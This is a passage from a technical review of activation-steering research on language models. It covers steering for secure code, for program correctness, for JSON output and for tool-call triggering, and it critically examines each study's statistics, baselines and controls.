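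Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strengths for each class by trying many settings on the same questions they used for the final scores, which favours steering. When they chose settings on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model in four classes and the results for deserialisation were identical, but the gain on code injection almost disappeared.

Each class has only 51 questions, except for path traversal, which has 70. Even if none of 51 programs is vulnerable, the true rate could be up to about 6%. The main results also rely on greedy decoding, with which steering raised the combined score for deserialisation from 20.8% to 94.1%. With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, steering raised it from 9.7% to only 39.6%.

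Yan and Yao's combined score multiplies the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones, which gives the share that are both only if the two properties are independent. They are not independent in CrypSteer's data. For steered Llama, multiplying the rates for secure and valid outputs gives 53.6%, but 57.2% of the programs were actually both. The large gains in DuoSteer do not depend on assuming independence. With cross-site scripting, at least 78% of the steered programs must have been both safe and correct, compared with at most 45% of the unsteered ones. For code injection, the published rates are consistent with either a gain or a loss in that share.

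GPT-4.1 judged correctness, but unit tests for three vulnerability classes showed changes in the same direction. Steering raised the share of Llama's programs that passed from 62.7% to 88.2% for deserialisation and from 43.1% to 51.0% for code injection, but lowered it from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting. Yan and Yao don't report syntax errors separately. Since a program that doesn't parse can't pass, at most 12% of the steered deserialisation programs had a syntax error.

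### A vector from fifty multiple-choice questions

Wendlinger and colleagues' steering method, SCS-Code, needs much less data. The researchers show the model a secure and an insecure Python program, labelled A and B in random order, and ask which one it would choose. They record the activation at each answer in turn and subtract one from the other. The average difference hardly changed after about 50 pairs.

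They tested the vector on 91 programming prompts with unit tests and used two static analysers to look for vulnerabilities. At α = 1, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose by 0.9 to 7.5 points in all six models. Unit-test results improved in Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder, hardly changed in Llama 2 and StarCoder2, and fell by 2.4 points in CodeLlama.

Wendlinger and colleagues expected steering to fail on code, and in early trials it did make models repeat tokens. In the final experiments, very few programs failed to compile. For each of the ten vulnerability classes with published counts, an average of at most 0.25 of the ten steered Llama programs per task failed. There is no matching count for the unsteered model. Adding a random vector of the same length changed Llama's unit-test results by only 0.3 points, so a vector of this length seems too small to do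 much harm unless its direction happens to matter.

At higher strengths, the security rate and the combined rate moved apart:

| Llama 3.1, strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes unit tests | 75.2% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| Passes and is secure | 49.3% | 52.9% | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| Secure, among distinct programs that compile | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.0% | 67.4% |

α = 3 looks like the best setting on the last measure, which ignores programs that fail to compile, but it is worse than no steering on the combined measure.

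#### The methods side by side

Lu and colleagues compared CrypSteer with SCS-Code and with Surgical Repair, a method by the author of *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026). Surgical Repair builds its vectors from pairs of instructions that ask for the same function in a secure and an insecure way. All three vectors had the same length and acted at the same layer, and the rates are for programs that were both secure and valid:

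| Model | No steering | Surgical Repair | SCS-Code | CrypSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 47.5% | 50.6% | 58.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeGemma | 21.3% | 23.8% | 25.0% | 26.5% |
| Qwen | 44.8% | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen-Coder | 50.6% | 51.0% | 51.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek | 55.8% | 56.6% | 55.0% | 60.9% |

CrypSteer had the highest security rate in every model, but in Llama, SCS-Code kept 3 percentage points more of the programs valid and had a slightly higher combined rate. The combined rates of these two methods differed clearly only in DeepSeek. Surgical Repair attributes insecure code to a conflict in the model's final layer, but Lu and colleagues added all three vectors at a layer nearer the middle, so the comparison may understate how well Surgical Repair works. They acknowledge that tuning the layer and strength for each method could improve its results.

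## Steering toward programs that pass their tests

Correct programs have no concrete feature in common, whereas secure programs often make the same choice, such as a stronger hash function. One failing program needs a different loop condition and another needs a new algorithm, so a constant vector cannot encode the fix, just as it cannot encode the right number of closing brackets. At most, the vector can help the model use abilities it already has. Studies of steering toward correctness score the generated code by running it against tests.

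In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) steered Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a problem description, three tests and the line `# Solution:`. The model used greedy decoding, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. Without steering, 29.9% of the programs were correct.

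### Choosing the features

Tahimic and Cheng used half the problems to choose SAE features, a tenth to set thresholds and strengths, and the rest to measure the results. They recorded which features were active at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. They dropped features that were active on more than 2% of general text and searched all 26 layers for the best of those that remained.

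For predicting errors, they ranked features by a t-statistic, which compares how strongly a feature is active before right and wrong programs and takes the spread of the values into account. For steering, they wanted features that behave like switches, so they used a separation score:

s = f(right) − f(wrong)

Here f is the share of prompts on which the feature is active. A feature that is active before 60% of right programs and 38% of wrong ones would score 0.22. The best feature scored 0.221, so it was far from cleanly separating right programs from wrong ones. Part of that score could be luck, because the search covered hundreds of thousands of features.

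The error predictor's high F1 score is weak evidence that it can tell wrong programs from right ones. Tahimic and Cheng call it reliable because it scored 0.821. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged programs that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong programs that are flagged). The published rates are consistent with a test set of 388 programs, 116 right and 272 wrong. With a precision of 70.3% and a recall of 98.5%, the predictor must have flagged about 381 of them. Flagging all 388 would have given an F1 of 0.824.

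The feature for predicting correct programs had a lower F1 score, 0.504, but was slightly more informative. About 36% of the programs it predicted would be correct were correct, compared with 30% overall. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error predictor signals an error, but at this threshold, this would leave only about 3 of the 116 correct programs unsteered.

### Repairs and new failures

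Steering toward right programs used a feature at layer 16 with a strength of 29. Tahimic and Cheng chose that strength to repair as many wrong programs as possible, without counting the right programs it broke. It fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and corrupted 14.66% of the right ones. The effect on the total depends on the share p that was right to begin with:

p' = p(1 − 0.1466) + (1 − p) × 0.0404

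| Right before steering | Lost | Gained | Right after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.4 points | 2.8 points | 28.4% |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 0.8 points | 69.1% |

At these rates, steering increases the number of correct programs only if fewer than about 22% were correct before steering. The first row is close to the experiment, where the rates correspond to 11 repaired programs and 17 broken ones. The second row assumes that a stronger model would respond the same way, which nobody has shown.

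In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, 38.4% of programs were right before steering. Steering with the same feature and strength repaired 2.93% of the wrong ones, so it would have to break fewer than 4.7% of the right ones to increase the total number of right programs.

Tahimic and Cheng report that both repair rates are statistically significant. However, greedy decoding writes the same program every time, so the repair rate without steering is exactly zero, and any disturbance that happens to fix a few nearly correct programs will beat that. In the type-prediction experiments, even random vectors corrected some answers. The relevant baseline is therefore steering with a control feature, and the control results from a second experiment, described below, are not encouraging.

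### Correctness or writing code at all

The layer-16 feature mostly raises the logits of spaces, tabs and comments. That looks like a feature for form, yet some of the repairs changed the algorithm. One task asked for a function that counts how often each character occurs in a string. Without steering, the model wrote this body:

`return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)`

This is valid Python, but it gives every character a count of zero. With steering, the model wrote a loop that goes through the string and adds 1 for each character. The feature acts at layer 16 of 26, so later layers can turn its effect into something other than white space, as they must have done when "say smile" changed a coordinate. A simpler possibility is that extra line breaks and indentation favour functions with several lines, which a loop needs, but this is a guess from one example.

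Steering also increased the share of attention on the tests at the last prompt token by 14.6 percentage points and reduced the share on the problem description. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that successful code depends on attending to the tests rather than the description. The tests do contain information about the logic. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) found that adding correct expected outputs to the prompt helped all five models it tested on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests, more than adding example inputs alone.

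But the tests also give the function's name and the order of its arguments. In the example prompt that Tahimic and Cheng print, the name `min_cost` appears only in the tests. A program that uses another name fails every test, even if its algorithm is correct. More attention to the tests could therefore correct a program's function name and argument order without improving its logic.

#### Removing the direction from the weights

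To find out whether the model needs this direction, Tahimic and Cheng used weight orthogonalisation. Every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W' = W − W dᵀd

where d is the feature's direction, written as a row of numbers with length 1. The subtraction removes the part of each matrix's output that lies along d, so no layer can write in that direction any more. The change is permanent and affects every token.

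Removing the direction corrupted 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature that did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Instead of working functions, the model wrote comments or empty strings. The comments were still relevant to the task, so the model apparently still had information about the problem but no longer wrote code for it.

Removing the direction stopped the model from writing code at all, which suggests that the model needs it to write programs of any quality. If the direction stood for correctness alone, removing it should have left programs that run but give wrong answers. The promoted tokens partly explain the loss of code, since they include indentation, which Python functions need. They don't explain the comments, because the feature promotes comments too, and removing it should have made them rarer.

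The control is also weak. It came from layer 1, and Tahimic and Cheng chose it only because it was equally common before right and wrong programs. A better control would be a feature that promotes indentation just as strongly but has no link to passing tests. If removing that feature also left only comments, the damage would be unrelated to correctness.

However, removing the control feature, an irrelevant direction, repaired 5.5% of the wrong programs and broke 19.0% of the correct ones. Adding the "correct" feature repaired 4.04% and broke 14.66%. This comparison is rough because removing one direction and adding another are different operations. But the ratios of repairs to breakages are so similar that the repairs could largely result from disturbing the model rather than steering it toward correctness.

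#### The feature that repeated the digit 8

Tahimic and Cheng also looked for a feature that would make programs incorrect while leaving them looking like Python. They chose the feature with the highest separation score favouring incorrect programs, 0.201, and searched for the steering strength that gave the best average of two measures: the share of correct programs it broke and the similarity of the tokens before and after steering.

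The search selected a strength of 287, almost ten times that of the other feature. At this strength, a function for the volume of a sphere turned into repeated 8s. The tokens this feature promotes most are nearly all variants of "eight", and it sits at layer 25, with almost nothing left in the model to turn that preference into anything else. Even the control feature ruined the output at this strength.

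Removing the "eight" direction from the weights repaired only 2.2% of the wrong programs, less than half as many as removing the control. Tahimic and Cheng accept that the separation score failed to find a feature for errors. That score, which also selected the "correct" feature, measures when a feature is active but not what it does to the output. Work on input and output scores in prose found that few features score well on both.

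### A single direction in two Qwen models

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study used contrasting examples to extract one correctness direction from each of two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. It tested the directions on MBPP+ using pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt.

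| Model | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | up by as much as 15.6% | down by up to 12.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | up by as much as 11.0% | down by up to 11.7% |

These percentages could be percentage points or relative changes, and the difference is considerable. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 66.3% of the 378 problems in MBPP+ without extra help. From that starting point, a gain of 11.0% would mean the following:

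| Meaning of 11.0% | New pass rate | Extra problems solved | Share of failures repaired, if steering breaks nothing | Share repaired, if it breaks 14.66% of right programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 77.3% | 42 | 33% | 61% |
| Relative increase | 73.6% | 28 | 22% | 50% |

Even the lowest of these repair rates is more than five times Gemma's 4.04%. The phrase "as much as" indicates that the figures come from the best settings, so some of the gain will be luck if the researchers chose those settings by their results on the test problems.

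The calculation assumes that the gain was measured on all problems. According to the abstract, adding the direction recovers failing programs, and subtracting it makes correct ones fail. If the vector was added only on problems the model had failed, the gain would not account for correct programs that the vector would have broken. Gemma would also improve by that measure, from 29.9% to about 32.7%.

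### Passing and compiling counted separately

A change in pass@1 alone cannot show whether steering affected syntax or logic. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) counted syntax and logic errors on MBPP+. The researchers steered DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model that starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Their steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for programs that passed and programs that failed.

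In a first experiment, the model solved 43.3% of the problems without steering and an average of 42.9% with random vectors of the same length. It solved 38.8% when Miglani and colleagues pushed it toward passing and 29.8% when they pushed it toward failing. A second experiment, on 30 problems, also recorded whether each program compiled:

| Vector | Passes | Compiles but fails | Does not compile |
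|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Toward passing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Toward failing | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| Random, added | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Random, subtracted | 14 | 10 | 6 |

Steering toward failure reduced the number of passing programs by ten and increased the number that did not compile by ten. The number that compiled but gave wrong answers stayed at 11. Some programs may have moved between groups in ways the totals don't show, but the net damage was entirely to syntax, even though the vector was derived from test results. The vector also did more harm than random vectors.

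The drops in the Qwen models are therefore weak evidence for a correctness direction. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) had already lowered coding performance on purpose, both in general and for Python. The case for the Qwen direction depends on the gains, and DiffuCoder showed none. However, the second experiment used 30 problems and could easily have missed a small gain.

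A steering vector can also raise pass@1 by correcting the form of the output, without improving the algorithm. For example, it can keep a model from writing an explanation where the test program needs code, or from stopping before the end of a function. Vectors for properties other than correctness can also help. Wendlinger and colleagues raised Llama's pass rate by about 3 points with a vector for security.

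### Why the results might differ

The simplest explanation is that the models differ. Gemma-2-2b is a small general model that fails 70% of MBPP problems, and no steering vector can supply an algorithm the model hasn't learned. The Qwen models specialise in code, so more of their failed programs may be almost correct, like the programs with mispredicted types that steering fixed. But a better model also writes more correct programs without steering, so the vector improves the overall score only if it breaks few of them.

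The vectors also differ, since the Gemma study used a single SAE feature, while a direction built from contrasting programs can also carry differences in style. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried to remove irrelevant differences by pairing programs that differed only in a small bug, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. These pairs did not produce better directions for picking the right program out of four. They tested four models, including the larger of the two Qwen models. The best prompt wording and the best token to read differed between the two benchmarks.

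That instability fits poorly with the ICML study's conclusion that correctness lies along a single axis. Successful steering would show that one direction has an effect, but not that it is the only one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses a separate test to find how many dimensions carry the effect. Outside code, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the correctness directions for different kinds of question were nearly at right angles in Qwen and Llama models. A direction found using short Python problems may likewise fail on other programming tasks.

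#### Reading the activations before or after the code

The position where the researchers recorded the activations may also matter. Tahimic and Cheng used the last prompt token, before there was a program to be right or wrong. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe at the same position to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a problem. The probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.88. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and the probe still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length.

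A probe for program correctness may only be detecting how hard the problem is for the model. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found that predictors of program correctness carry over between benchmarks largely because they detect problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking several programs for the same problem. Adding a direction that represents how easy a problem is would not make the problem easier for the model to solve.

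Activations from finished programs avoid this if researchers compare attempts at the same problem, as Miglani and colleagues did. Their probes distinguished programs that differed only in a small edit, such as `<` changed to `<=`, with an AUC of 0.67. The two positions can also yield different vectors. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which tested medical questions, vectors from the end of the prompt and from the last token had cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.17.

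Even a good probe may not give a useful steering vector. Miglani and colleagues suggest that labeling a program "right" or "wrong" is too coarse to guide its repair, because failures with the same label need different edits, and that steering might work better if it targeted particular errors. Some evidence supports this. Yan and Yao built a separate correctness vector for each class of vulnerability and used it with their safety vector, which improved the combined safety and correctness score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in all five classes. *CodeCircuit* (2026) goes further by tracing the computation behind an individual program and intervening on it to fix the faulty logic.

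## Steering toward a format: JSON and tool calls

A vector built from passing programs can raise the pass rate just by keeping the model in the right format. Other researchers target the format itself, trying to make a model answer in JSON or issue a tool call. Their vectors have to produce the format, whereas those in the work on drawings and secure code only had to avoid disrupting it.

### Vectors built from instructions

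In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built vectors from pairs of prompts that differ only in an instruction. One prompt might ask for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi, and the other for the same facts as valid JSON. They took the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token over many such pairs and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u.

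They did not use a fixed strength for format instructions. At each token, they calculated how much of u to add:

c = z̄ − h·u

h' = h + cu

Here h·u is how far the activation already extends along u, and z̄ is the average of that figure for prompts that contain the instruction. After the addition, the activation always extends exactly z̄ along u. This resembles clamping an SAE feature, except that the target is a typical value instead of a multiple of the maximum. If z̄ were 20, for example, the rule would work like this:

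| h·u before steering | Amount added | h·u after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 26 | −6 | 20 |

The push is therefore stronger the less the activation resembles a request for JSON. However, z̄ comes from the last prompt token, while the steering acts at every token in one layer, so a value that suits the start of an answer may not suit a closing bracket in the middle of it.

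Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each vector by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it promotes. In Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, the JSON vector most strongly promoted `[{`, `json`, `JSON` and a backtick followed by `{`. All of these are likely to appear near the start of a JSON answer, but most would be errors halfway through one.

Such a vector can also capture the topic of an instruction rather than the behavior it calls for. When the researchers built vectors from instructions not to use a certain word, many of the vectors made that word more likely. Subtracting a vector built from instructions to include the word worked better. A JSON vector could likewise make a model write about JSON as well as format its output as JSON.

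### JSON with and without the instruction

The tests used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and four instruction-tuned models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. When the prompt did not mention the required format, steering raised accuracy across all format instructions from about 10% to about 30%. When it did, accuracy was already between 60% and 90%, and steering helped noticeably in two of the four models.

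These averages include easier demands, such as writing only in lowercase. For each model and instruction, the researchers searched for a layer where steering improved accuracy on validation prompts. If they found none, they did not steer. For JSON, the search chose these layers:

| JSON instruction | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the prompt | none | none | 16 | none |
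| In the prompt | 6 | 13 | none | 10 |

So the vector could replace the written instruction only in Mistral, and in the other three models it could only reinforce the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues plot the JSON accuracies but don't give the exact numbers. They show that steering Gemma 2 2B at later layers, with the instruction in the prompt, reduced both accuracy and fluency.

The search may have missed layers that worked. It used eight prompts per instruction, so a single answer could decide the outcome. It also stopped each answer at 384 tokens, so a vector that made the model write long, correct records could have looked useless. Finally, it rejected any layer that produced text that was extremely predictable under GPT-2, which is a sign of repetition. JSON with the same keys in every entry is repetitive too, so this filter might have removed some good layers.

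Another instruction was to put a title in double angle brackets. Steering helped in only one model and one prompt setting, and it sometimes made models repeat characters, as in `<<<`. This repetition would be expected if the vector makes an opening delimiter more likely at every position, including right after the delimiter.

#### The cost in quality

To measure quality, GPT-4o wrote up to five yes-or-no questions about each request and answered them for each response, without seeing the format instruction. The quality score was the share of "yes" answers. When the prompt contained the instruction, steering lowered this score slightly in three of the four models. Without the instruction, the drop was somewhat larger, but comparable to the drop from adding the instruction as text. Much of the drop seems to come from answering in the required format, whether steering or a text instruction produces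 it.

Some individual answers were much worse. A Phi-3 answer steered toward capital letters began repeating the same two sentences, and its score fell from 1 to 0.4. Stolfo and colleagues attribute such cases partly to incomplete format checks. For example, IFEval checks whether an answer has the requested sections but not whether they contain anything, so a search for the most accurate layer can choose one that produces empty or repetitive sections.

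### A near-perfect score on the same model

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* reports a far better result for JSON in Gemma 2 9B, one of the models for which Stolfo and colleagues found no useful layer without the instruction. The study, from October 2025, also left the instruction out of the prompt. It compared a difference-in-means vector with single SAE features and with one extra word:

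| Change to the model or prompt | JSON accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 97.56% |
| The word "JSON" at the end of the prompt | 67.07% |
| Feature for JavaScript and JSON code structures | 43.9% |
| Feature for JavaScript syntax and JSON processing | 25.61% |
| Feature for structured elements in technical documents | 0% |

The percentages fit a test set of 82 prompts, of which the vector would have failed on two.

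The difference in strength could explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study. The comparison used a fixed weight of 2. If the vector had its raw length, this weight adds twice the average change that the written instruction causes, while Stolfo and colleagues' rule moves the activation only as far as the average. The limits of their layer search could explain the rest.

The study took the five SAE features most active with the instruction in the prompt and dropped any that were also among the five most active without it. This selects features that respond to a request for JSON. Such features do not necessarily make a model produce what they detect, as the work on input and output scores found for prose. The study tested the features only one at a time, so a combination might work better.

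Every answer steered with the difference-in-means vector began with "fastjson", the name of a Java library. A JSON parser rejects text that starts with a bare word, so the check behind the 97.56% score must have ignored or removed the word, and other software could not have read the answers as they stood. The vector clearly made the model switch from prose to JSON. The word alone doesn't explain the switch, because adding "fastjson" to the prompt worked less well than the vector.

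### From 86.8% to 24.4% valid JSON

*From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* (Panahi, 2026) describes six experiments and reports the opposite result. The main task was to find personal details in a text, such as names and email addresses, and list them in JSON with a label for each. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million parameters and no instruction tuning.

Panahi computed a steering vector from 100 pairs of examples. The positive examples were well-formed JSON with the right details, and the negative ones were either malformed JSON or wrong answers. During generation, Panahi added the vector at layers 12 to 15 of the model's 24, with α between 0.5 and 5. The same vector method was then applied to fine-tuned versions of the model. The table shows how many of 500 outputs were valid JSON:

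| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 86.8% | 24.4% |
| Layers 12 to 15 fine-tuned | 67.4% | 42.2% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 96.6% | 36.8% |

Fine-tuning all layers with the steering vector switched on gave only 31.6% validity, compared with 96.6% for full fine-tuning alone. Panahi reports losses of 31 and 36 percentage points for the two steered versions with all layers fine-tuned, but measures them against the model with only four layers fine-tuned. Measured against full fine-tuning alone, the losses are 60 and 65 points. Validity in the fine-tuned models fell roughly in proportion to the steering strength α, and every strength that Panahi tried reduced it.

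A modest error rate per token can cause a drop this large. If a typical answer had 50 form tokens and errors were independent, raising the error rate per form token from about 0.3% to 2.8% would lower validity from 86.8% to 24.4%.

Panahi prints this steered output:

`[{"text: john@example.com, label": email}, {text": John Doe, "label: name}`

The steered output has its braces, colons and commas in the right places, and its names and labels are correct, but it is missing 12 of the 16 quotation marks and the final square bracket. The unsteered output also lacks that bracket, so steering damaged only the quotation marks in this pair.

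#### Blocking invalid tokens

Panahi then gave up on steering and used constrained decoding with a fine-tuned model. A separate program repaired outputs that still did not parse:

| Measure | Fine-tuned model | With blocking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 98.0% | 100% |
| F1 for the details found | 0.900 | 0.858 |
| Recall | 0.876 | 0.806 |
| Generation time | 2.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

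The repair program had to fix 13.8% of the outputs, which Panahi attributes to the limit of 512 tokens. Only about 86% parsed directly, compared with 98% from the same kind of model without blocking. Blocking invalid tokens cannot complete a record that the length limit cuts off, so the score of 100% depends on the repairs. The model also had lower recall, meaning it missed more of the personal details.

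### Does steering suit meaning but not syntax?

Panahi concludes that steering works for meaning and fails for syntax. A vector can make an answer more or less formal or helpful, but JSON is either valid or invalid, and a constant vector cannot track its open brackets and quotation marks. As with closing parentheses, though, the model does this tracking itself, and the vector only has to leave it intact. We still need to explain why this vector disrupted the model so badly.

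The JSON experiments used a difference-in-means vector, so they don't show how an SAE feature would have performed. The article's title nevertheless attributes the failure to "Anthropic's SAE steering".

The vector also combined a direction for syntax with a direction for finding the right details, because it was the average difference between two sets of examples and the negative set mixed broken JSON with wrong answers. Steering improved neither the syntax nor the details, and the F1 score for the details fell from 7.7% to 1.5%, although much of that drop could reflect outputs that no longer parsed.

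Panahi reports no test with a random vector of the same length, so the drop in validity to about 24% may have come from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction. In that case, a smaller vector might have been harmless. In other researchers' controls, random vectors hardly changed Llama's unit-test results in the work on secure code, but they stopped some of DiffuCoder's programs from compiling.

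The sixth experiment was meant to show that the same method works for meaning. Panahi built three more vectors from 100 pairs each and tested them on 50 prompts at several strengths:

| Target | Without steering | Best steered result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality (reading grade) | 11.78 | 11.82 | 0.870 |
| Technical vocabulary (density) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.846 |
| Helpfulness (human rating, 1 to 5) | 1.84 | 2.18 | 0.042 |

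The vectors for formality and technical vocabulary had no measurable effect, although both are matters of degree. Helpfulness improved, but its p-value of 0.042 is weak evidence because it is the smallest of three, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.126. Choosing the best of several steering strengths also makes a chance result more likely. At α = 5, the answers were less helpful than without steering.

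Panahi treats this as partial support for the distinction between meaning and syntax, but a simpler explanation, that these vectors did not work well in this model, fits at least as well. A convincing test would need a vector that clearly changes meaning in the same model, at a strength where a syntax vector still does damage.

### Entering a format and keeping to its rules

Panahi's failure and the successes with other models are compatible, because the vectors were used for different tasks. Without an instruction, Gemma and Mistral normally answer a question in prose, so the vector has to change how the answer starts, for example from an ordinary word to `{`. After the brace, the model can continue in JSON on its own, much as it continues in C++ after an `#include` line.

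Panahi's model already wrote valid JSON in 86.8% of its answers, so there was little to gain from steering it toward the format. The remaining errors needed different corrections in different places, such as a quotation mark in one answer and a bracket in another. Steering could fix few of these errors and could disturb the output wherever the model was already right.

A vector computed from prompts with and without an instruction to write JSON points from prose toward JSON. In Panahi's pairs, by contrast, both sides could be attempts at JSON, and the faulty ones could be faulty in many ways. If those faults have little in common, averaging across the pairs cancels the useful part of the vector and leaves accidental differences between the two sets.

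Steering strength could matter just as much. Stolfo and colleagues' rule steers at one layer and adds less as the activation approaches its target. Panahi added a fixed amount at four layers in a row. If the vectors at those layers were similar, the total added to the residual stream by the last layer was about four times the stated amount. The vectors that corrected mispredicted types were also added at several layers, but only at one token.

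*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) identifies fixed settings as a general weakness of steering for instructions. It calls the result "oversteering", where emphasizing an instruction makes the text worse. Its method, DIRECTER, edits stored keys and values and adjusts the steering strength at each step according to how plausible the next token is.

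The model's size is another possible cause. A model with 494 million parameters may have smaller leads at its form tokens than one with 7 or 9 billion. The lack of instruction tuning is a less convincing explanation, because Stolfo and colleagues steered base Gemma models with vectors from the instruction-tuned versions, and the base models also followed format instructions more often.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would add a JSON vector only until the model writes its first brace, and compare the share of valid outputs with the share from steering every token. One method for tool calls comes close, because it steers only once, before the model writes anything.

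### Triggering a tool call

To call a tool, a model has to write a special marker followed by a JSON record with the tool's name and its arguments. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that often fail to write the marker. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last prompt token to tell requests that need a tool from those that don't. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was 0.9996, but the model called a tool for only 11 of the 96 test requests that needed one.

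The probe may be picking up on how a request is worded, at least in part, rather than on whether it needs a tool. Wang and colleagues assembled the requests from public datasets using filtering rules, so requests that need a tool may also be worded differently from those that don't.

A separate test showed that the direction affects the model's output as well as being readable. The researchers added the difference-in-means vector for the two kinds of request and measured the logit of the opening marker. It rose by 0.21 at α = 0.25 and by 0.84 at α = 1. Quadrupling the strength quadrupled the effect, as the linear approximation for small strengths predicts. Subtracting the vector at the same strengths lowered the logit by 0.22 and 0.94, while random vectors changed it by less than 0.05.

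#### The gate

Always adding this vector would also cause tool calls where none are needed. ASA, short for Activation Steering Adapter, therefore works in four steps at the last prompt token:

1. A classifier assigns the request to one of four domains: mathematics, code, search or translation.
2. A probe for that domain estimates the probability p that the request needs a tool.
3. A gate g is set to +1 if p is above a threshold τ, to −1 if p is below 1 − τ, and to 0 in between.
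4. The method changes the activation once, and the model then writes its answer without further steering.

The change is

h' = h + gα(v_domain + βv_global)

Here v_domain comes from the requests in one domain, v_global comes from the requests in all domains, and β sets the weight of the global vector. With the gate, the same vectors can make a tool call more or less likely.

#### Calls made and calls that work

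Wang and colleagues tested ASA with greedy decoding. They counted a call as soon as the marker appeared, then checked three things separately: whether the record parses, whether the tool's name is on the list for that domain, and whether the arguments are present and properly formatted. The published rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model correspond to these counts at α = 4, with 96 requests that need a tool and 96 that don't:

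| Outcome | No steering | ASA | ASA without the gate | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed calls made | 11 | 34 | 35 | 10 |
| Unneeded calls made | 14 | 5 | 48 | 8 |
| Calls with a valid format | 100% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Calls with a permitted tool name | 96% | 74% | 72% | 94% |

ASA tripled the number of needed tool calls and cut the number of unneeded ones by almost two thirds, raising the F1 score for triggering from 0.18 to 0.50. Without the gate, the model made about as many needed calls, but it also called a tool for half of the requests that did not need one.

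Still, the model missed 62 of the 96 needed calls, even though the probe separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly. A program could use such a probe to decide when to write the opening marker itself, then let the model write the rest of the call. Wang and colleagues do not report this simple alternative, so it's unclear how much the steering vector adds to the probe.

The calls mostly kept their format, which fits the idea that a vector applied once, before generation, does little harm to later form tokens. The size of the loss is uncertain because Wang and colleagues report the share of correctly formatted calls at α = 4 as 95% in one place and 88% in another. In the results with the lower figure, the share fell from 100% without steering to 94% at α = 1 and 86% at α = 3, a larger loss than their description of the format as stable suggests. Their check is also more lenient than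 a JSON parser, since it accepts records written as Python values.

The accuracy of tool names fell more. Without steering, 1 of 25 calls named a tool that was not on the list, compared with 10 of 39 with ASA. Some of the new calls may be harder, because the unsteered model would not have attempted them. But the vector that triggers the call also seems to influence which tool the model names. The share of permitted names fell to 63% when the researchers deliberately used the wrong domain's vector, and rose to 80% when they supplied the correct domain instead of relying on the classifier.

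Even so, ASA produced more usable calls. The study's success rates work out to 27 calls with steering, compared with 10 without it, that were needed, were properly formatted and used a permitted tool. These checks do not test whether the arguments were right for the request.

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave a somewhat higher F1 of 0.57. But it produced 44 unneeded calls, and only 65% of its calls had a valid format. LoRA used the same small set of examples as the steering vectors, so more training data might have improved it considerably.

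#### Larger and smaller models

ASA raised the triggering F1 from 0.38 to 0.64 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, after the researchers chose a deeper layer and a strength of 3. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The Llama result uses the best strength for each domain, which overstates the benefit of steering if the researchers chose those strengths from the test results.

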